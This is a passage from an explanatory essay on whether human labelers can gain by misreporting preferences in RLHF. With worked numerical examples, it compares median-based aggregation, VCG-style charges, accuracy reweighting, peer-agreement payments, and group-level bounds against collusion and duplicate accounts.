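Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in their model if labelers answer without noise and the system faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Yet the Borda theorem implies that RLHF can be manipulated. The results may differ because their system settles two-way choices by vote share instead of picking the top-scoring output among three or more.

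In the Borda example, three of the five labelers rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C but falsely report B, C, A. Suppose the trained model faces each pair equally often and chooses between the two responses at random, with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities.

| Choice | Everyone honest | The two lie |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 60%, B 40% | A 42%, B 58% |
| A or C | A 100% | A 78%, C 22% |
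| B or C | B 100% | B 82%, C 18% |

The lie helps the two labelers on the first choice but hurts them on the others. Across the three choices, B wins as often as before, but A wins less often and C, which they like least, wins more often, so the lie leaves them worse off overall. It would benefit them if users only ever asked the model to choose between A and B, which is why training has to match how the model is used.

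The test supports the explanation and shows that both parts matter. If the model still faces two responses at a time but always picks the higher-scoring one, the lie works because B now beats A and C still loses to both. If the model instead chooses among all three at random, with chances proportional to the exponential of their scores, the lie raises B's chance from 40 to 51 percent and C's from 0 to 11 percent. The two labelers then gain if they value A less than about half as much as B, with C's value set to zero. Of the four combinations, only random choice between two responses reliably removes the gain from this lie.

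Noise in the answers also creates a reason to lie, even in that favourable case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when honest labelers answer with Bradley–Terry probabilities, each can gain by answering as if they felt more strongly, and that more exaggeration is always better. A labeler who would honestly pick B over A 60 percent of the time does better by always picking B. In this setting, if everyone exaggerates as much as possible, the noise disappears and the system behaves like a random dictatorship, with the same welfare as if one had been adopted from the start.

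A chatbot can choose from a vast number of possible replies, and developers train it to favour those with high scores. The Borda result is therefore usually the better guide to whether people can gain by lying.

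## Which training methods and payments make honesty pay?

Some proposals limit what a labeler can change by lying, while others charge labelers for their influence or reward them for accuracy. Each relies on an assumption about what labelers want, and most protect only against labelers who lie without coordinating with others.

### Taking the median

Suppose three people must settle on one length for a chatbot's answers, and their ideal lengths are 2, 5 and 9 sentences. The mean is 5.3 and the median is 5. If the person who wants 9 asks for 20 instead, the mean rises to exactly 9, but the median stays at 5. This person can change the median only by asking for less than 5, which would make the answers even shorter.

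The median is strategyproof when each person has an ideal point and likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point on either side. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that people can have any preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extended this idea to RLHF with a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed answers most probable. The method again treats each labeler's utility as a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and humour, and has four steps:

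1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from that labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's answers. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible selection, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

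The last step makes the method cautious. Suppose humour is the only feature and ranges from −1 to 1. If all the possible medians are positive, the method chooses as much humour as it can. If some are positive and others negative, it chooses a neutral level.

### Why the features must form a box

Taking medians feature by feature doesn't prevent lying if the features trade off against each other. Suppose a chatbot can give a serious answer, which scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on humour, or a joke, which scores 0 and 1. Three labelers have these weights:

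| Labeler | Accuracy | Humour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

The joke wins 4 to 3. But if labeler 1 claims an accuracy weight of 6, the median for accuracy rises to 5 and the serious answer wins. Labeler 1 then gets 3 instead of 2, while total welfare falls from 12 to 9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average feature values a policy can achieve form a box, so the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. In this example, the assumption would require an answer that is both accurate and funny, and another that is neither. All three labelers would want the first, and the method would choose it.

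If each feature can vary independently within a fixed range (a box) and the reported weights are known exactly, the best policy for the median weights sets each feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. The method then amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so it is strategyproof for the same reason as the choice-by-choice voting that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied.

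The box is a strong assumption. With ten features, the model would need an output at each of the box's 1,024 corners for a single prompt. But real features often conflict, as brevity and completeness do.

### What the guarantees are worth

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, and estimation errors bring back a small incentive to lie. Suppose a labeler slightly prefers humour and honestly picks the funnier of two outputs 55 percent of the time. After 25 comparisons, there is a 31 percent chance that the labeler has picked the less funny output more often and so appears to dislike humour. The labeler can avoid this risk by exaggerating and always picking the funnier output. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that worthwhile exaggeration never reverses the sign of a weight and leaves their welfare guarantee intact.

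With *d* features, *k* labelers and *n* comparisons per labeler, they prove two bounds that hold with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{welfare loss} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Welfare is the average over labelers, and κ<sub>i</sub> and κ\* measure data coverage, or how well the comparisons reveal the weights that matter, with larger values meaning worse coverage. Coverage is poor, for example, if a labeler never sees two outputs that differ in humour, because the developer then can't learn how much that labeler values it. The bound on lying requires good coverage of every possible policy, because a lie could lead to any of them, while the welfare bound requires it only for the best policy. Coverage depends only on which outputs labelers compare, so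 their answers can't affect it.

The table shows the bounds for ten features and 100 labelers, with both coverage factors set to 1.

| Comparisons per labeler | Gain from lying | Loss from using the median | Loss from estimation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The bound on lying becomes small fairly quickly, but the welfare bound does not. If features range from −1 to 1 and each labeler's weights form a vector of length at most 1, no policy can lose more than about 6.3, so a welfare bound of 10 is uninformative. Reducing the welfare bound in the last column to 1 takes 100,000 comparisons per labeler. At one comparison a minute, that is more than 200 eight-hour days for each of the 100 people. The omitted constants make the welfare bound even looser, because they include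 a factor that is at least 4 and grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

The method may do better than this bound. The factor of *k* arises because the proof changes one labeler's weights at a time and adds up the effects on the median. But a median can't move further than the largest change in any of the numbers used to compute it. Bounding each feature this way removes the factor of *k*, though the errors then add up across features and each feature needs good coverage.

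There is a more serious problem with the claim that the loss from using the median shrinks as the number of labelers grows. According to the published abstract, the method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and samples increase, given suitable coverage. The preprint's proof treats labelers' weights as independent draws from a distribution with few extreme values, and concludes that their median is close to their mean. That conclusion fails in a skewed population, where the median and mean differ however many people the developer asks.

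Suppose humour ranges from −1 to 1, and 60 percent of labelers give it a weight of 1 while the other 40 percent give it −4. The median weight is 1, so the method chooses maximum humour, which gives an average welfare of −1. The mean weight is −1, so minimum humour would be better, with an average welfare of 1. More labelers or comparisons will not close this gap, though it would not arise in a symmetric population, where the median and mean coincide. The students who badly need information about the Pell Grant are in the position of the 40 percent. Using the median stops them from exaggerating, but it also leaves out how much they need the information. The preprint reports no experiments that would show how often this matters.

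### Charging for influence

A developer who wants to take account of how strongly people feel can make it costly to claim a strong preference. Sun and colleagues do this by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. The developer still chooses the model with the highest total reported utility, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. But each group pays for the loss that its participation causes everyone else:

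$$\text{charge}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

*W<sub>−i</sub>* is the other groups' total reported utility, minus the same penalty.

Suppose there is no penalty in the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z. Without labeler 1, the developer would choose Y, which is worth 1 to labeler 2. If labeler 1 reports honestly, Z wins and labeler 2 gets 0.8, so labeler 1 pays the difference of 0.2 and keeps a net benefit of 0.6. If labeler 1 makes X win by understating the value of Z, labeler 2 gets only 0.1, so labeler 1 pays 0.9 for a response worth 1 and keeps a net benefit of only 0.1.

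This works in general because a group's net benefit equals its own true utility plus *W<sub>−i</sub>* for the chosen model, minus an amount the group can't affect. If the group reports honestly, the developer maximizes that sum. The same argument applies if a group lies about its size. Labeler 1 could make X win by claiming to be a group of four, but would still pay 0.9.

In the Llama-2 experiment, the charges rose with the size of the lie, and honesty gave the highest net benefit in every setting Sun and colleagues reported. They also considered errors in the reward models. If each reported value reaches the developer with an error of at most ε, a group of *w* people can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting its preferences. On a scale where each member's favourite output is worth 1, a group of five could gain at most 0.2 with an error of 0.02, which might not justify the effort of working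 out a profitable lie.

Computing the charges takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train an additional model for each group, leaving that group out. Ten departments would require eleven training runs, and a thousand separate labelers would require 1,001. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training. But a group's report affects those versions, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. Alternatively, the developer can train without each group but stop early. This preserves the incentive to be honest, but the final model may serve the other groups better than the partly trained one does, in which case the developer owes the excluded group money.

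Developers usually pay labelers rather than charge them. Sun and colleagues' theory partly addresses this problem because it lets the developer add any amount that doesn't depend on a group's own report. If each labeler received a fee of 1, labeler 1 would take home 0.8 in cash after an honest report and 0.1 after the lie. But even honest labelers would earn less when their tastes changed the result at others' expense. That would be awkward in a public consultation, where organisers want to hear from people who disagree.

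The scheme also assumes that people can put a monetary value on a model's behaviour, and it applies only to objectives that add up utilities, which excludes MaxMin-RLHF. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. But payments avoid the 1/*k* limit on strategyproof methods, because a labeler who claims a very strong preference may have to pay for it.

### Rewarding accuracy and effort

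Labelers may care more about their standing or their pay than about the model. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) assumes that labelers want as much weight as possible in the developer's decisions over many rounds of training. In each round, labelers report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer later observes which response customers preferred and reduces each labeler's weight in proportion to the average squared error of their reports.

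Squared error rewards honesty because a labeler minimizes their expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. If a labeler thinks there is a 70 percent chance that customers will prefer a response, reporting 70 percent gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 100 percent gives 0.30. With five labelers, 100 rounds and the step size that Hao and Duan recommend, a labeler who always reported honestly would end with about three times the weight of one who always exaggerated this way.

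Hao and Duan prove that the developer's average error per round approaches that of the most accurate labeler. Their simulations, which used Reddit summaries with randomly generated preferences, are consistent with this. Simple averaging and taking the median don't have this property. Hao and Duan also argue that the median doesn't keep labelers honest, because labelers who want their own report to be chosen will converge on a common answer, whatever they believe. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about the median, which concerns people who care about the outcome.

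The same difference in motives limits the reweighting scheme. A campaigner could answer routine questions honestly to build up weight, then use it on a question about abortion. The scheme also assumes that labelers expect customers to share their preferences. A labeler who knows their tastes are unusual would do best to predict what customers will like rather than report their own preferences. Reweighting therefore suits projects that use labelers to forecast customers' reactions, but not projects in which the labelers' own preferences are meant to count.

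Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan address effort as well as honesty in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. When there is no later outcome to check against, a developer can pay labelers for agreeing with one another, but they might all agree by always picking the first output without reading either. The proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, is meant to rule out such uninformed agreement and reward effort. In the abstract, the researchers say they "hope to prove" its guarantees. If pay depends on agreement, people with minority tastes could still have a reason to hide them, even if the scheme makes them read carefully.

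### Collusion and duplicate accounts

A rule that protects against one liar may fail against two who cooperate. Suppose a developer uses the median rule with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1. Each of three labelers gives a different feature a weight of 3 and the other two a weight of −2. If everyone is honest, all the medians are −2, so the rule sets every feature to 0 and everyone gets 0. But two labelers can agree to claim that they like each other's favourite feature. The rule then sets both of those features to 1. The two who lied get 1 each, the third labeler gets −4, and total welfare falls from 0 to −2.

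Charges are also vulnerable. Suppose a third labeler with the same tastes as labeler 1 joins the X, Y, Z example. The table shows each labeler's benefit after charges, ignoring the penalty term.

| Who falsely reports 0 for Z | Winner | Labeler 1 | The ally | Labeler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 1 | X | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Labeler 1 and the ally | X | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

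Labeler 1 loses by lying alone, as the theory requires. When both labelers lie, neither pays anything, because X would still win if either one left.

In the original example with two people, labeler 1 could create an ally by opening a second account and reporting 0 for Z from both. Neither account would pay, and labeler 1's net benefit would rise from 0.6 to 1. Sun and colleagues' guarantee covers a group that overstates its size in a single report, because that group pays for its whole effect on the others, but splitting the same influence between accounts avoids the charge.

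Duplicate accounts also let people manipulate the median when preferences lie on a line. The person who wants nine-sentence answers can open two more accounts and ask for 9 from each, which makes the median 9. Under the reweighting scheme, someone with a poor record could start again under another name if the developer gave newcomers full weight.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, take a different approach by limiting how much a whole group can gain through coordinated lying. They define a group as everyone with the same first choice, and assume it wants the model to produce that output as often as possible. If the group makes up a share *w* of the population, the probability of its first choice after any lie by its members must be at most

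$$\gamma_1 w + \gamma_2, \qquad \text{with } \gamma_1 > 0 \text{ and } \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

At γ<sub>1</sub> = 1, a group with 20 percent of the population can never get more than 20 percent, but at γ<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 the limit rises to 60 percent, so the bound is weak unless γ<sub>1</sub> is close to 1. Individuals may still gain by lying within the limit. RLHF without a penalty fails the test for every γ<sub>1</sub>, because a small change in the reports can switch the model entirely from one output to another.

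Random dictatorship achieves γ<sub>1</sub> = 1, but pooled comparisons don't always show how many people put each output first. If half the labelers rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and nobody puts B first. If half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but half the labelers put B first. Kim and colleagues' method therefore works out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy that follows those shares closely.

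Sometimes the comparisons are enough to determine each output's share of first choices. In the Borda example, A beats B by 60 to 40 and everyone prefers both to C. An output's share of first choices can't exceed its share of the vote in any comparison, so the shares must be 60 percent for A, 40 for B and none for C. The two liars who moved A to last place wouldn't change these shares, and a policy that chose outputs in these proportions would still choose B only 40 percent of the time.

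If two of five participants favour B and each opens one extra account, B's apparent share rises from 40 to 57 percent. A developer who hires contractors can check who they are, but the organisers of an open consultation would need some way to ensure that each account belongs to a different person.
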